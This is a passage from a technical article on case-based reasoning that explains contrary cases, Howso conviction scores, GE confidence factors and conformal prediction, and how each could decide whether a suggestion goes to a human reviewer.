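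Tax and Duin tried a more local unit, the distance between the nearest stored case and that case's own nearest neighbour. According to Dalitz, outlier detection with this unit failed in their first experiments and later succeeded on one data set, but only with very few cases per class.

A simple alternative is to compute the distance to the nearest contrary case for every stored case as well. If 95% of the stored cases have a longer distance than the query does, the query is unusually close to a case with a different action. This comparison works in any unit, but the reviewer still can't tell from it whether the nearby contrary case is a warning or a clerical error.

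### Wrong records and missing actions

A single bad record can have a large effect, because b depends on only one case. Suppose every situation near the query calls for A, but somebody has recorded one nearby case as B. That record may be the only contrary case that counts in Dasarathy's measure, although it would barely matter in a vote among nine. Dalitz calls the measure "very susceptible to outliers" for this reason.

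More data makes the problem worse. Suppose that a random 1% of records have the wrong action. The probability of at least one false contrary case is 39% among 50 cases near the query and over 99% among 500. As a hospital treats more patients of a certain kind, votes among similar cases become more reliable, but the distance to the nearest contrary case shrinks towards zero because there are more chances for a mistake.

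The system can lessen this effect by using the third or fifth nearest contrary case, or by removing isolated records first, as the trust score can. It can also show the contrary case to the reviewer. A doctor may notice that a dose of 500 should have been 50, which she could not learn from the distance alone. The opposite mistake, recording a real contrary case as A, is harder to find because the case then counts as support for the suggestion and the display shows a longer distance to the next contrary case.

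A system also can't find a contrary case for an action that nobody has recorded. If a car's case base contains only left turns, right turns and driving straight on, the nearest contrary case will never be one in which the driver braked. The current situation may be far from every recorded right turn and still require the car to stop. If every stored case has the same action, there is no contrary case at all, and a system programmed to treat "none found" as "very far away" will always act on its own.

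Dalitz ran into this problem with a Greek chant book printed in 1847. When a sign had broken into pieces, each piece belonged to no known class, but its class probabilities still had to add up to one. He explains that adding an "unknown" class would not help, because nobody can estimate from the stored cases what unknown things look like. Checking the distance to the nearest case of any kind would catch some of these queries, but it would miss the car that needs to brake if the recorded features don't include the child in the road.

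### Several contrary cases, and actions that are numbers

The system in the patent can return the nearest case for each alternative action instead of one contrary case. A driver whose car suggests turning left would see the most similar case in which a car went straight on and the most similar one in which it turned right. In the nine-case example, both are 1.2 away. The system can also return several cases with the same alternative action, which makes a single bad record easier to spot.

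When there are several distances, the inventors propose comparing the smallest, the largest or the average with the threshold. This choice can determine whether a person sees the suggested action. If the nearest "straight on" case is 1.2 away, the nearest "turn right" case is 6.0 away and the threshold is 3.0, the car will ask for help if it uses the smallest distance but act alone if it uses the average (3.6) or the largest. Only the smallest distance shows how close the query is to the nearest case with a different action.

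When the action is a number, such as a speed, almost every stored case differs a little from the suggestion, so finding the nearest case with a different action is not helpful. The inventors instead look for the case with the largest ratio of action distance to context distance, which is one whose situation was similar but whose action was very different.

The ratio can pick out trivial differences, however. Suppose the suggested speed is 50 km/h and there are three candidates for the contrary case.

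| Recorded speed | Context distance | Ratio in the patent | Ratio using surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 km/h | 0.5 | 10 | 0.32 |
| 20 km/h | 2.0 | 15 | 0.69 |
| 49 km/h | 0.05 | 20 | 0.17 |

By the patent's ratio, the best contrary case is the one at 49 km/h, which hardly disagrees with the suggestion. The last column uses the method for "boundary cases" from the 2025 paper, where Hazard and colleagues describe them as lying just past the edge of a plateau in the data. The system divides the surprisal of the difference in action by the surprisal of the differences in action and context together. If the deviation for speed is 5 km/h and the context distances are surprisals, the 49 km/h case's difference of 1 km/h has a surprisal of only 0.01 because it is well within the normal uncertainty. The case at 20 km/h, the one a driver would want to know about, now ranks first.

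A very high ratio can also mean that a record is wrong or that a factor, perhaps ice on the road, went unrecorded. If two cases have identical contexts but speeds of 50 and 20 km/h, no distance formula can separate them.

### Archetype cases

The patent's archetype cases are those farthest from the cases with other actions. The system can instead pick the most central case among similar cases. The inventors argue that an archetype is the case least likely to have an incorrect action. If the query is close to an archetype, the system can act without review.

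Showing an archetype makes sense for a query deep inside its group. For a query near the boundary, an archetype is poor evidence, for the same reason that Doyle and colleagues preferred marginal cases. The fact that one man was over the alcohol limit after 25 units does little to show that a man who drank 8 was over it too. The farthest case may also be an outlier, since a typing error that turns 9 units into 90 would make that case an archetype.

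### Real contrary cases and invented ones

A system can also describe the boundary by changing the query until the suggestion changes. Hazard and colleagues' 2025 paper contains a simple version called boundary values. For each feature, the system finds the smallest change that would lead to a different action while the other features stay the same. If the action is a number, it finds the smallest change that would shift the prediction by more than its typical error. For a predicted dose of 50 mg with a typical error of 4 mg, the boundary value for body weight is the smallest change in weight that would move the dose by more than 4 mg.

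This method changes one feature at a time, so it can make a suggestion look more stable than it is. Suppose the action changes when the sum of two features reaches 10, and both are now 4. Either feature alone would need to rise by 2, but a rise of 1 in both would be enough.

The altered query is a synthetic counterfactual. Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, list problems with the usual ways of generating them. The search can produce a huge number of candidates, so it has to balance getting a different action against changing the query as little as possible. Even then, the result may differ from the original query in more than four features. It may also be absurd, for example by advising a loan applicant to earn a million dollars or change gender.

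Real contrary cases avoid the last problem because they actually occurred. Keane and Smyth give the example of an 80 kg man who drank six units in an hour on an empty stomach and was over the limit. A good contrary case is an identical man who drank the same amount over an hour and a half and was under the limit. A bad one is a woman of the same weight who had eaten a full meal and drunk 6.5 units over three hours. She was also under the limit, but she differed from the first man in four ways, so it is hard to see which differences mattered.

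Keane and Smyth then counted how often good contrary cases exist, which they defined as cases that differ from the query in at most two features. They compared every pair of cases with different outcomes in 20 well-known data sets, and in nearly all of the sets under 1% of the pairs qualified. The highest figure was 1.5%, in a data set of 9,291 blood-alcohol cases. They required exact matches on the other features, which is strict for measurements such as weight, but the share typically remained very low when they allowed a 1% tolerance.

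Each query needs only one good contrary case, so these percentages don't mean that 99% of queries lack one. The blood-alcohol data contain about 19 million pairs, and 1.5% of those is about 285,000, or an average of about 60 good contrary cases for each stored case. In the Iris data, by contrast, 0.3% of 7,500 pairs is about 22, so at most about 45 of the 150 flowers can have a good contrary case. The shortage is real in small collections with many measured features but less certain in large ones.

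The limit of two features also measures how easy a case is to understand, not how close it is. Keane and Smyth base it on research into how people learn categories, and they say that nobody had specifically tested it for explanations of this kind. The second flower in the Iris table differs from its nearest contrary case in three features, by 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 cm. That contrary case is a bad counterfactual by their definition, but a botanist deciding whether to trust the suggestion would want to see it.

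Keane and Smyth's solution combines the two kinds. Their system looks for good pairs already in the case base, such as two drinkers who differ only in drinking time, and uses them as patterns for making a similar change to the query. The changes are more plausible than random ones, but the resulting case is still synthetic, and a machine-learning model supplies its outcome.

For a reviewer, how the outcome was determined matters more than whether the case is plausible. In a real contrary case, somebody breathalysed the second man and found him under the limit, whereas in a synthetic one the system calculates that he would be. A synthetic counterfactual can therefore show where the system changes its suggestion and which features it relies on, and a reviewer may notice that the change makes no sense. But it adds no new facts about the world, and if the system has put the boundary in the wrong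 place, the counterfactual will be wrong in the same way.

### Answering a contrary precedent

When the other side cites a contrary case, one with the opposite outcome, lawyers have long responded by "distinguishing" it, which means pointing to a relevant difference. HYPO, an early system for American trade-secrets law, generated arguments of this kind. Prakken and Ratsma, in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, adapt such arguments to explain the outputs of machine-learning systems.

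Their example has two precedents and a new case, in which the plaintiff accuses the defendant of misusing a secret. The suggested winner of the new case is the plaintiff.

| | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting precedent | Defendant deceived plaintiff; plaintiff took security measures | Information available elsewhere; plaintiff disclosed it to outsiders | Plaintiff |
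| Contrary precedent | Defendant bribed an employee | Information available elsewhere; plaintiff disclosed it to outsiders | Defendant |
| New case | Defendant bribed an employee; plaintiff took security measures | Product can be reverse-engineered; plaintiff disclosed the secret to outsiders | Plaintiff (suggested) |

The new case differs from the contrary precedent in three factors, but only two of them help the plaintiff. She took security measures, unlike the earlier plaintiff, and the information in the earlier case was available elsewhere. The third difference, that her product can be reverse-engineered, favours the defendant and makes the contrary precedent harder to argue against. In general, a difference is relevant if it is a point for the suggested outcome that only the new case has, or a point against it that only the contrary precedent has.

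An ordinary distance counts all three differences in the same way, so the reverse-engineering factor moves the contrary precedent farther away when it should make that precedent a stronger objection. A system that only counted differences could also suggest the wrong outcome. The new case differs from the supporting precedent in four factors, so the system would treat the contrary precedent as nearer and suggest that the defendant should win. A contrary precedent with no relevant differences from the new case is a serious objection to the suggestion, however great the distance.

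Both precedents differ from the new case in relevant ways, so neither settles it. In Prakken and Ratsma's model, an imaginary proponent of the suggestion then tries to remove the supporting precedent's differences by substituting comparable facts. She argues that bribery is as improper a way to get a secret as deceit, and that a product anyone can reverse-engineer is much like information available elsewhere. If she makes both substitutions, the supporting precedent has no relevant differences from the new case and defeats the contrary one. Prakken and Ratsma call this reply "Transformed".

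Prakken and Ratsma prove that the proponent can always win if there is a precedent to cite and the model contains a reply to every distinction. She can win even when the precedents require the opposite outcome, because she may reply that a difference doesn't matter without putting anything in its place. Prakken and Ratsma admit that such a justification is weak. A reviewer should therefore judge the content of the system's answer to the contrary case, in this example by asking whether bribery and deceit are equivalent, and give no weight to the mere existence of an answer.

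## How conviction scores are computed and what they mean

A distance of 1.2 to the nearest contrary case is hard to interpret without knowing which distances are normal. A conviction score compares a case with what is normal by dividing the expected surprisal, which is an average over many cases, by that case's observed surprisal.

On the scale that Hazard and colleagues set out in 2019, a case with a conviction of 1 is exactly as surprising as the average case. A conviction of 0 means infinite surprisal, so the system had treated the case as impossible. Infinite conviction means no surprisal, and the case is so redundant that deleting it would have no effect.

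For a coin that comes up heads 99 times in 100, the expected surprisal is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 4.6, or about 0.056. Dividing this by the surprisal of each outcome gives heads a conviction of 5.6 and tails a conviction of 0.012. With a fair coin, both sides have a conviction of exactly 1.

The scale is lopsided because all cases more surprising than average score between 0 and 1. A case twice as surprising as expected scores 0.5, and one half as surprising scores 2. Low scores aren't necessarily rare. If surprisals follow an exponential distribution, about 37% of cases score below 1 and 14% score below 0.5.

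The definition does not specify what the system measures the surprisal of or which cases it averages over. Diveplane and its successor Howso have defined both in several ways since 2018.

### Prediction conviction

Prediction conviction compares the query's distance from its neighbours with the typical size of the system's errors. The calculation begins with the distance contribution, written φ, which is the harmonic mean of the distances to the k nearest cases:

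φ = k ÷ (1/d₁ + 1/d₂ + … + 1/dₖ)

In the patent's nine-case example, the sum in the brackets is 6.537, the same total as in the weighted vote. The distance contribution is therefore 9/6.537, or 1.377. (The 2019 formula also lets the designer raise the distances to a power, which is 1 here.)

Next the system combines the residuals of all the features into a single typical error r, on the same scale as the distances.

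To turn the distance into a surprisal, Hazard and colleagues assume that distances follow an exponential distribution with an average of r. They chose this distribution because it adds the fewest assumptions when only the average is known. The probability of a distance of at least φ is then e^(−φ/r), and its negative logarithm is simply

surprisal = φ/r

If r is 1, the probability is about 25% and the surprisal is 1.377. If the average surprisal across the case base is 1, the query's conviction is 1/1.377, or 0.73, which means the query is somewhat more surprising than the average stored case. The 25% depends on the choice of distribution, and according to the paper, a log-normal distribution often appears in practice.

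The table shows what happens when the distances or the residual change while the average surprisal stays at 1.

| Situation | φ | r | Surprisal | Conviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nine cases | 1.377 | 1 | 1.38 | 0.73 |
| Same cases, larger errors | 1.377 | 2 | 0.69 | 1.45 |
| All distances and errors doubled | 2.754 | 2 | 1.38 | 0.73 |
| One case moved from 1.2 to 0.01 | 0.085 | 1 | 0.09 | 11.7 |

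The second row should worry a reviewer, because the score has doubled even though the query is no closer to its neighbours and the system is worse at predicting values in this part of the case base. The formula makes sense as a measure of novelty, since a gap of 1.4 is unusual when values normally vary by 0.1 but not when they vary by 2. It makes much less sense as the "proxy for accuracy" that Hazard and colleagues propose in their patent, because larger errors raise the score.

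The effect appears only when the neighbourhood is noisier than the rest of the case base. If the errors double everywhere, the expected and observed surprisals both halve, so the conviction doesn't change. A hospital with poor records throughout will therefore get the same scores as one with good records and the same patients.

Hazard and colleagues warn that a prediction with high conviction may be unreliable if its residuals are wide. When conviction is low and the residuals are wide, they say, more cases similar to the query may help. A reviewer who sees "conviction 1.45" without the residual can't tell whether the query is close to well-understood cases or in a noisy region of the data.

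In the last row, a single near-duplicate dominates the harmonic mean, as it would the weighted vote, so the query looks very ordinary even though the other eight cases are no closer to it. An accidental copy of one record could have this effect.

The recorded actions also don't affect the distance contribution if the system measures distance by context alone. The nine cases could all have action A or split evenly between A, B and C, and φ would still be 1.377. The patent allows the system to include actions in the calculation. Disagreement among the neighbours could then affect the score, but it could do so by raising the residual, which raises the conviction.

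### Familiarity conviction

Familiarity conviction measures how far a case departs from the usual spacing of the case base. The system calculates each case's distance contribution and divides it by the total to get that case's share. The shares add up to 1, so with n cases the average share is 1/n.

The system then replaces one case's share with this average and measures how much the whole set of shares has changed. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, which is zero when they are identical. The familiarity conviction is

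average divergence over all cases ÷ divergence for this case

After the replacement, the shares no longer add up to exactly 1. If the system rescales them, which the published formula leaves unsaid, the divergence for a case with share s is

s ln(ns) + ln(1 − s + 1/n)

Hazard and colleagues explain the purpose with a grid of evenly spaced cases. A new case added very close to one of the grid points is easy to predict because it has a close neighbour, but it is unusual because it doesn't fit the grid's even spacing.

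Prediction conviction and familiarity conviction can differ greatly even in a small example. Suppose 99 cases lie in a 9-by-11 grid, one unit apart, and a new case is added 0.1 units outside one corner. If the system uses only the nearest neighbour, the new case and the corner case each have a distance contribution of 0.1, and the other 98 cases each have 1. With equal residuals everywhere, the new case's prediction conviction is the average contribution divided by its own, 0.982/0.1, or about 9.8. Its familiarity conviction is only 0.02. The new case is therefore far less surprising than average by prediction conviction, but about fifty times as surprising as average by familiarity conviction.

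The corner case also scores 0.02, although it was an ordinary part of the grid until its neighbour was added. The formula can't show which of the two was added.

The other 98 cases have a familiarity conviction of about 81. The two odd cases produce nearly all of the average divergence, so the ordinary cases look extremely unsurprising by comparison. A score of 1 means that a case has average divergence, and no case in this grid does. Anyone setting a threshold for familiarity conviction needs to look at the spread of scores first.

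The paper suggests using the two measures together to find and remove cases that are easy to predict but unusual. This helps someone who maintains a case base, but for a reviewer the extra case near the corner may be good evidence. It could be, for example, a second patient who happened to resemble an earlier one.

### Similarity conviction

Banerjee, Hazard and colleagues (2023), in *Surprisal Driven k-NN for Robust and Interpretable Nonparametric Learning*, introduced a cheaper measure that compares a case only with its neighbours:

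similarity conviction = average distance contribution of its neighbours ÷ its own distance contribution

Suppose a query's distance contribution is 1.377. If its neighbours' distance contributions average 0.5, its similarity conviction is 0.36, because the neighbours lie much closer together than the query lies to them. If those contributions average 3, its similarity conviction is 2.2. The query is equally far from its neighbours in both cases, but that distance is normal in a sparse region.

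The three versions treat an unusual case differently, as the grid shows. In the second row of the table, the extra case lies 10 units from the grid instead of near the corner. The system again uses one neighbour and equal residuals.

| Added case | Prediction | Familiarity | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 from a corner | 9.8 | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| 10 from the grid | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

All three scores are low for the distant case, but they differ widely for the near-duplicate. Its similarity conviction is 1 because its only neighbour, the corner, has the same small distance contribution. With two neighbours, the second comes from the undisturbed grid and the similarity conviction rises to about 3.2. Whether the case looks normal or suspiciously ordinary therefore depends on k, the number of neighbours used.

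Banerjee and colleagues call a case an "inlier" if it is anomalous because it lies unusually close to others. They say inliers should have high similarity conviction but a familiarity conviction well below 1. They concede that similarity conviction may miss some inliers.

In 2025 Hazard and colleagues kept the name but changed the quantities. Distance is now surprisal, and the distance contribution has become a "surprisal contribution", the expected surprisal of a case given its influential cases. If S is this figure for the case in question, then

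similarity conviction = average S of its influential cases ÷ its own S

Using an ordinary average instead of a harmonic mean makes the query's score much less sensitive to a single near-duplicate. If the nine distances are surprisals and each case counts equally, S is 1.41. Moving one case from 1.2 to 0.01 reduces S only to 1.28, whereas the harmonic mean falls from 1.38 to 0.085. The lower sensitivity helps a reviewer who wants to know whether there is broad experience of a situation, but it makes the score less useful for finding near-duplicates.

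The company recommends treating a case as anomalous when its similarity conviction is 0.5 or lower, which means it is at least twice as surprising as expected. Hazard and colleagues chose this threshold because it performed best on a set of anomaly-detection tests, and they say users can adjust it depending on how serious false alarms and missed anomalies are. Those tests concern unusual cases, so the threshold doesn't directly indicate whether a suggestion is wrong.

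Similarity conviction also handles noise differently. The system divides differences by a deviation, so noisy features produce smaller surprisals. If a query and its neighbours all lie in the same noisy region and the system uses local deviations, both the numerator and denominator of the ratio shrink. This largely prevents noise from raising the score, but readers also can't detect noise from the score. A patient whose illness nobody can predict may have a similarity conviction of 1 because the neighbouring patients were equally hard to predict.

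A group of bad records can look normal for the same reason. Suppose a faulty sensor produced 40 readings that lie close together but far from all other readings. Each reading's influential cases are other faulty readings with a similar S, so all 40 have a conviction of around 1. A new faulty reading from the same sensor will look normal too.

The 2025 paper also defines "surprisal contribution conviction", which has the same formula. It favors similarity conviction partly because calculating local deviations takes more computing, and partly because most people have no intuition for nats, the unit of surprisal when the logarithm is natural, whereas "twice as surprising" should mean more to users.

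### Residual conviction

Residual conviction applies to one value within a case. It compares the system's typical error for a feature with its actual error on that value, so a reviewer can compare features with different units. The 2025 paper gives the example of a grape that might be unusually large, sour or oddly shaped. A size that is huge for a grape might be normal for a small apple, so the prediction has to take the type of fruit into account.

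The basic idea is a ratio of typical error to actual error. If the system is usually wrong by 4 cm when it predicts height, an error of 8 cm gives a conviction of about 0.5. Hazard and colleagues adjust both errors for uncertainty. For an error e and a deviation δ, the adjusted error is

E(e) = e + ½e^(−e/δ)(3δ + e)

where the e at the base of the exponent is the usual mathematical constant, about 2.718. The residual conviction is then E(typical error) ÷ E(actual error). With a typical error of 4 cm and a deviation of 1 cm, the results are as follows.

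| Actual error | Residual conviction |
|---|---|
| 0 cm | 2.71 |
| 4 cm | 1.00 |
| 8 cm | 0.51 |
| 12 cm | 0.34 |

Conviction is finite even for a perfect prediction, because the adjusted error can never fall below 1.5 times the deviation. The maximum score varies between features. If the typical error equals the deviation, as it might for a very predictable feature, the maximum is 1.16. A score of 1.16 then means that the value was exactly as predicted, though a reviewer could easily mistake it for a mediocre score.

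The formula requires an actual value, and the action in a query doesn't have one yet. Residual conviction therefore can't measure whether "turn left" or a dose of 50 mg is correct. It can check the inputs, for example by showing that a patient's recorded weight is implausible given her height and age. This check may be valuable if the system based its suggestion on a typing error.

Reviewers can also use conviction scores to check the evidence. Suppose the nearest contrary case has a dose of 500 mg, but the system predicts 50 mg from the other cases. With a typical error of 4 mg and a deviation of 1 mg, the residual conviction of that dose is 0.009. This low score gives the reviewer a reason to look up the original record before treating the case as evidence against the suggestion. The record may still be correct, since the patient may have needed an exceptional dose.

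### Conviction of features

The 2019 paper also defines conviction for whole features. The system leaves out one feature at a time and calculates the surprisal that remains. A feature's conviction is the average remaining surprisal over all trials, divided by the surprisal that remains when that feature is left out.

Suppose a case base has three features and an expected surprisal of 2.0.

| Feature left out | Remaining surprisal | Contribution | Conviction |
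|---|---|---|---|
| Body weight | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.20 |
| Temperature | 1.8 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Age | 2.1 | −0.05 | 0.86 |

A feature's contribution is the fall in surprisal when it is left out, as a fraction of the original 2.0. Body weight has the highest conviction because leaving it out removes the most surprisal. This is the opposite of the usual interpretation, in which a high score means that something is unsurprising. Hazard and colleagues caution that conviction is related to feature importance but isn't the same thing.

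The conviction ratios in the patent show where a feature is noisy. Hazard and colleagues call a feature locally stable and globally noisy if its conviction is high near the query and lower elsewhere. The opposite pattern suggests the feature is noisy where the system is about to rely on it. A noisy feature is a reason to consult a person, although the patent gives no threshold for the ratio.

### Why both low and high scores can need review

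A low score usually means that a case lies outside the normal pattern. The system then has little relevant experience, so it makes sense to ask a person. But with familiarity conviction, a low score can also mean that the case is too close to another one, as in the grid.

Hazard and colleagues say that an overly high score can also be a cause for concern, because some users don't want actions that are too "usual". They propose filtering out both extremes, so that the system acts by itself only on suggestions with moderate conviction, though they say a high score is acceptable in some circumstances. They don't give figures for either limit.

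Very high scores are also worth checking for practical reasons. An insurance claim that matches an earlier one almost to the penny may be a copy. A high prediction conviction may come from one duplicated record or from large residuals. A reviewer who looked only at the 11.7 in the earlier table might approve the suggestion without noticing that a single case had caused the high score.

In the patent, Hazard and colleagues set no such upper limit for prediction conviction. With a threshold of 1, the query with noisy neighbours would score 1.45 and go ahead automatically, while the same query with more predictable neighbours would score 0.73 and go to a person. This is the wrong way round if review is meant to catch errors.

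High conviction is also used to choose cases for deletion. These cases add almost no information, so removing them saves memory and can make the system faster. Ten nearly identical patients who all recovered are redundant for describing the range of patients, but they are better evidence about a treatment than one patient would be. Deleting nine of them would leave a reviewer with less evidence unless the system recorded how many cases the remaining one represented.

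### Why conviction is not the probability of being right

Conviction can exceed 1, so it isn't a probability. Rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 wouldn't make it the probability that a suggestion is right, because none of the formulas for cases includes how often suggestions were right.

A conviction score of 1 can occur with an error rate of 50% or with one close to zero. Both sides of a fair coin have a conviction of 1, and anyone who predicts the coin will be wrong half the time. Each colour of a traffic light that is red half the time also has a conviction of 1, but a car that has learned to stop at red will almost always choose correctly.

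The probability in the formulas is unrelated to the vote. In the nine-case example, A gets 54.7% of the vote, while 25% is the probability of a distance of at least 1.377, assuming an exponential distribution. A reviewer can't calculate that probability from the conviction score alone, because it also depends on the average surprisal. A score of 0.73 corresponds to 25% if the average surprisal is 1, but to about 1.6% if the average is 3.

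Conviction might still be related to accuracy, since unusual queries may well be harder to answer. A system's owners could check this against past results and fit a curve that converts conviction into an estimated error rate. Without that comparison, a conviction of 2 means only that something was half as surprising as expected, not that the answer is twice as likely to be right.

### One name for several quantities

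The company's patents used the word "conviction" loosely from the start. In the 2022 patent, Hazard and colleagues say that they sometimes shorten both "familiarity conviction" and "prediction conviction" to "conviction". They define certainty or conviction more generally as the expected information gain from adding a case, divided by the actual gain. They list 13 examples of measures the system may use to calculate it, from Shannon entropy to the Gini coefficient.

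The earliest patent in the family contains three independent claims, each with its own conviction function. Hazard and colleagues claim:

- a measure of how much the suggested case distorts the case base, which matches the patents' description of familiarity conviction;
- a measure of the information needed to describe the suggested case's position relative to the others, which matches prediction conviction;
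- a measure of how important the case's features are for making predictions.

The type of conviction score used can determine whether a person sees a suggestion. Suppose the system requests human review when the score is below 1, and the suggested case is the extra one near the corner of the grid. The system would request review if it used familiarity conviction, which is 0.02 for this case, but would act without review if it used prediction conviction, which is 9.8.

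Another difficulty with the first two claims is that the score belongs to the suggested case, and the query affects it only by determining which case the system suggests. If two patients are at distances of 0.1 and 10 from the same suggested case, the score is the same for both, although the case is much better evidence for the closer patient. A reviewer therefore needs to know whether a displayed conviction score belongs to the query, to a stored case or to a single value.

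Another patent, *Anomalous data detection in computer based reasoning and artificial intelligence systems*, goes further by counting the distance contribution itself as a conviction score. This score is a locally weighted average distance to the nearest neighbours, not a ratio. It rises as a case becomes more isolated, whereas similarity conviction falls.

The main versions differ both in what they measure and in what they compare it with.

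| Version | Main quantity | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction (2019) | Distance to neighbours ÷ typical error | All cases |
| Familiarity (2019, 2023) | Change in the shares of distance | All cases |
| Similarity (2023) | Distance to neighbours | The neighbours' own distances |
| Similarity (2025) | Surprisal given influential cases | The same figure for those cases |
| Residual (2025) | Error in one value | Typical error for that feature |

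Banerjee and colleagues list familiarity, similarity and residual conviction as the main types. They leave out prediction conviction but keep its formula for surprisal. For judging single cases, the 2025 paper defines residual and similarity conviction but neither of the two versions from 2019. Howso refers users of its current software, the Howso Engine, to its technical paper for an explanation of the methods. The 2025 definitions are therefore a better starting point than the patent formulas for interpreting a score from the software.

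Conviction can also be a setting that the user chooses. When the 2025 system generates a synthetic value, it draws from a distribution whose spread is the residual divided by the chosen conviction. With a residual of 4 cm, a setting of 2 gives a spread of 2 cm and a setting of 0.5 gives a spread of 8 cm. A high setting gives values close to the stored ones, but they may still be wrong.

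## Certainty scores fitted to past errors, and scores with guarantees

None of the conviction formulas uses a record of how often the system was right. Because every stored case has a known action, a designer can build such a record by hiding each case's action, letting the system solve the case from all the others, and checking the answer. William Cheetham and his colleagues at General Electric (GE) based certainty scores on this idea, although their first patent on the subject used a simpler method.

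### Confidence scores at General Electric

In *System and method for estimating a measure of confidence in a match*, Cuddihy and Cheetham (1998) wanted to diagnose faulty medical scanners from their error logs. A new log might closely match a stored one even though the same messages had led to several different repairs, so they gave each stored case its own curve for converting similarity into confidence.

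To draw the curve for one case, the system goes through the other cases from most to least similar. It marks a point at the first case with the same repair, and another each time it reaches a case with a new repair. The confidence at each point is 1/N, where N is the number of different repairs found so far. Straight lines join the points.

Suppose the stored scanner needed a new power supply. The most similar case (0.9) needed the same repair, the next (0.7) needed a new circuit board, and the third (0.5) needed a new cable. The confidence at these similarities is 1, 0.5 and 0.33, so a new log with a similarity of 0.8 gets a confidence of 0.75.

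1/N does not depend on how many cases had each repair, so this 0.75 is not a success rate. Even if nine power-supply cases came before the circuit-board case, the confidence there would still be 0.5.

Cheetham, Varma and Goebel report in *Case-Based Reasoning at General Electric* (2001) that a confidence measure made GE's scanner system, ELSI, more accurate and easier to maintain. Users with limited computing skills added hundreds of cases and diagnosed thousands of problems over several years with little help from the developers. The paper doesn't give ELSI's accuracy with and without the measure.

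Cheetham (2000), in *Case-Based Reasoning with Confidence*, proposed a statistical method that uses information the system produces while solving a problem. Gates, Kisby and Leake (2019), in *CBR Confidence as a Basis for Confidence in Black Box Systems*, set out the steps as they applied them:

1. Choose a scale that converts error into confidence. On Cheetham's scale, an error below 5% earns a confidence of 0.75 to 1, an error of 5% to 10% earns 0.5 to 0.75, and a larger error earns less than 0.5.
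2. List some indicators, such as the similarity of the closest case with the suggested solution, or the share of the k nearest cases that have it.
3. Use an algorithm called C4.5 to build a decision tree that predicts from the indicators whether a solution will be correct. Keep the indicators nearest the top of the tree.
4. Remove each stored case in turn, solve it from the rest, and record the indicators and the error.
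5. For each indicator, fit a curve that predicts the error, and convert the predicted error into confidence with the scale.
6. For a new query, find the confidence for each indicator and take the average.

A confidence of 0.75 on this scale corresponds to a predicted error of 5%, not a 75% chance that the solution is right.

GE tested a confidence score of this kind on house prices. The case base held every property sold in California in the previous five years, and the system predicted whether the error in each estimate would be low, medium or high. It predicted a low error for 63% of the properties tested, and the average error on those was 5%. The company could send the others to a human appraiser. Cheetham and colleagues don't give the average error for the other 37%, so we can't tell whether the score separated the more accurate estimates from the less accurate ones.

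*Method for estimating the value of real property* (Cheetham and Bonissone, 2001), a GE patent on house valuation, describes a confidence score that needs no fitting. The score can be the average similarity of the comparable houses. In the worked example, five houses have similarities between 0.58 and 0.95, and the score is 0.77. Their adjusted prices all lie between 192,000 and 202,000 dollars, but the score would still be 0.77 if they ranged from 100,000 to 300,000. The fitted method could learn from the held-out cases that a wide spread of prices goes with large errors, provided that the spread was included among the indicators.

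### From past errors to a threshold

Bonissone and Cheetham (2011), in *Process for determining a confidence factor for insurance underwriting*, a patent filed in 2002, also explain how to choose the threshold for letting the system act without a person. Their system puts each life insurance applicant in a rate class, which determines the premium. To fit the score, it classifies each past application using the others and compares the result with a decision certified as correct.

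The patent illustrates the method with 573 applications. Each result earns or loses points, and large mistakes cost the most.

| Result | Applications | Points each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct class | 242 | +4 | +968 |
| One class off | 214 | −1 | −214 |
| Two classes off | 99 | −6 | −594 |
| Three or more off | 18 | −11 | −198 |

The totals add up to −38, so on this scale, automating none of these decisions would be slightly better than automating all of them. The system has to identify the applications it does well on.

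The system does so one indicator at a time. For the number of retrieved cases, it sorts the applications into ten ranges and averages the points in each. It then replaces negative averages with zero and divides the rest by the highest average. In the patent's example, the result is zero below 22 retrieved cases and reaches 1 at 40. The system repeats this for up to nine indicators and uses the lowest result as the confidence factor.

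Taking the lowest indicator value avoids counting the same evidence twice when indicators overlap. It also lets a single low value make the whole score low. If three indicators give 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the confidence factor is 0.1, while their average is 0.63. A reviewer would probably want to see a query that has many similar cases but no agreement among them, and an average could hide it.

Bonissone and Cheetham choose the threshold that maximizes the share of applications the system would decide, multiplied by the average points it would earn on them. This product equals the total points divided by the size of the case base, so the best threshold is the one that earns the most points overall. In their example it is about 0.55. Applications that go to a person score zero, so the formula ignores the cost of the underwriter's time and any mistakes she makes.

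A score fitted to past errors can be imprecise where there are few cases. Only 41 of the 573 applications fall in the lowest range of retrieved cases. If 20 of those were correct, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 34% to 64%. Duplicates are a worse problem because they make the system look more reliable than it is. If an insurer has stored the same application twice, the system will use one copy to solve the other. A designer who uses the same cases to pick the indicators, the curves and the threshold needs fresh cases to test how well they work.

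### Conformal prediction

A score fitted to past errors carries no guarantee about future ones. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others developed, provides a limited guarantee. The system returns a set of actions instead of a single action, and the designer decides in advance how often the set may leave out the right one.

The method needs a score that is higher the worse an action fits the query. One choice is the distance to the nearest case with that action, divided by the distance to the nearest case with any other action. For the suggested action, this is the ratio a/b in Dasarathy's measure. In the nine-case example, the nearest A is 1.1 away and the nearest B and C are both 1.2 away, so A scores 1.1/1.2, or 0.917, and B and C each score 1.2/1.1, or 1.09.

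To find out whether 0.917 is high, the system computes the same score for some calibration cases, which are past cases it has kept out of the case base. For these it uses the action that somebody recorded. Suppose there are 19 of them, of which three score at least 0.917 and one scores at least 1.09. The p-value of an action is

p = (calibration scores at least as high + 1) ÷ (calibration cases + 1)

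The system keeps every action whose p-value is above the chosen error level.

| Action | Score | Calibration scores at least as high | p-value | At a 5% error level | At a 15% error level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.917 | 3 | 0.20 | Keep | Keep |
| B | 1.09 | 1 | 0.10 | Keep | Drop |
| C | 1.09 | 1 | 0.10 | Keep | Drop |

At an allowed error rate of 5%, the reviewer sees all three actions and learns only that the evidence can't rule any of them out. At 15%, she sees only A. At 25%, the set would be empty, because even A fits this query worse than actions usually fit their queries.

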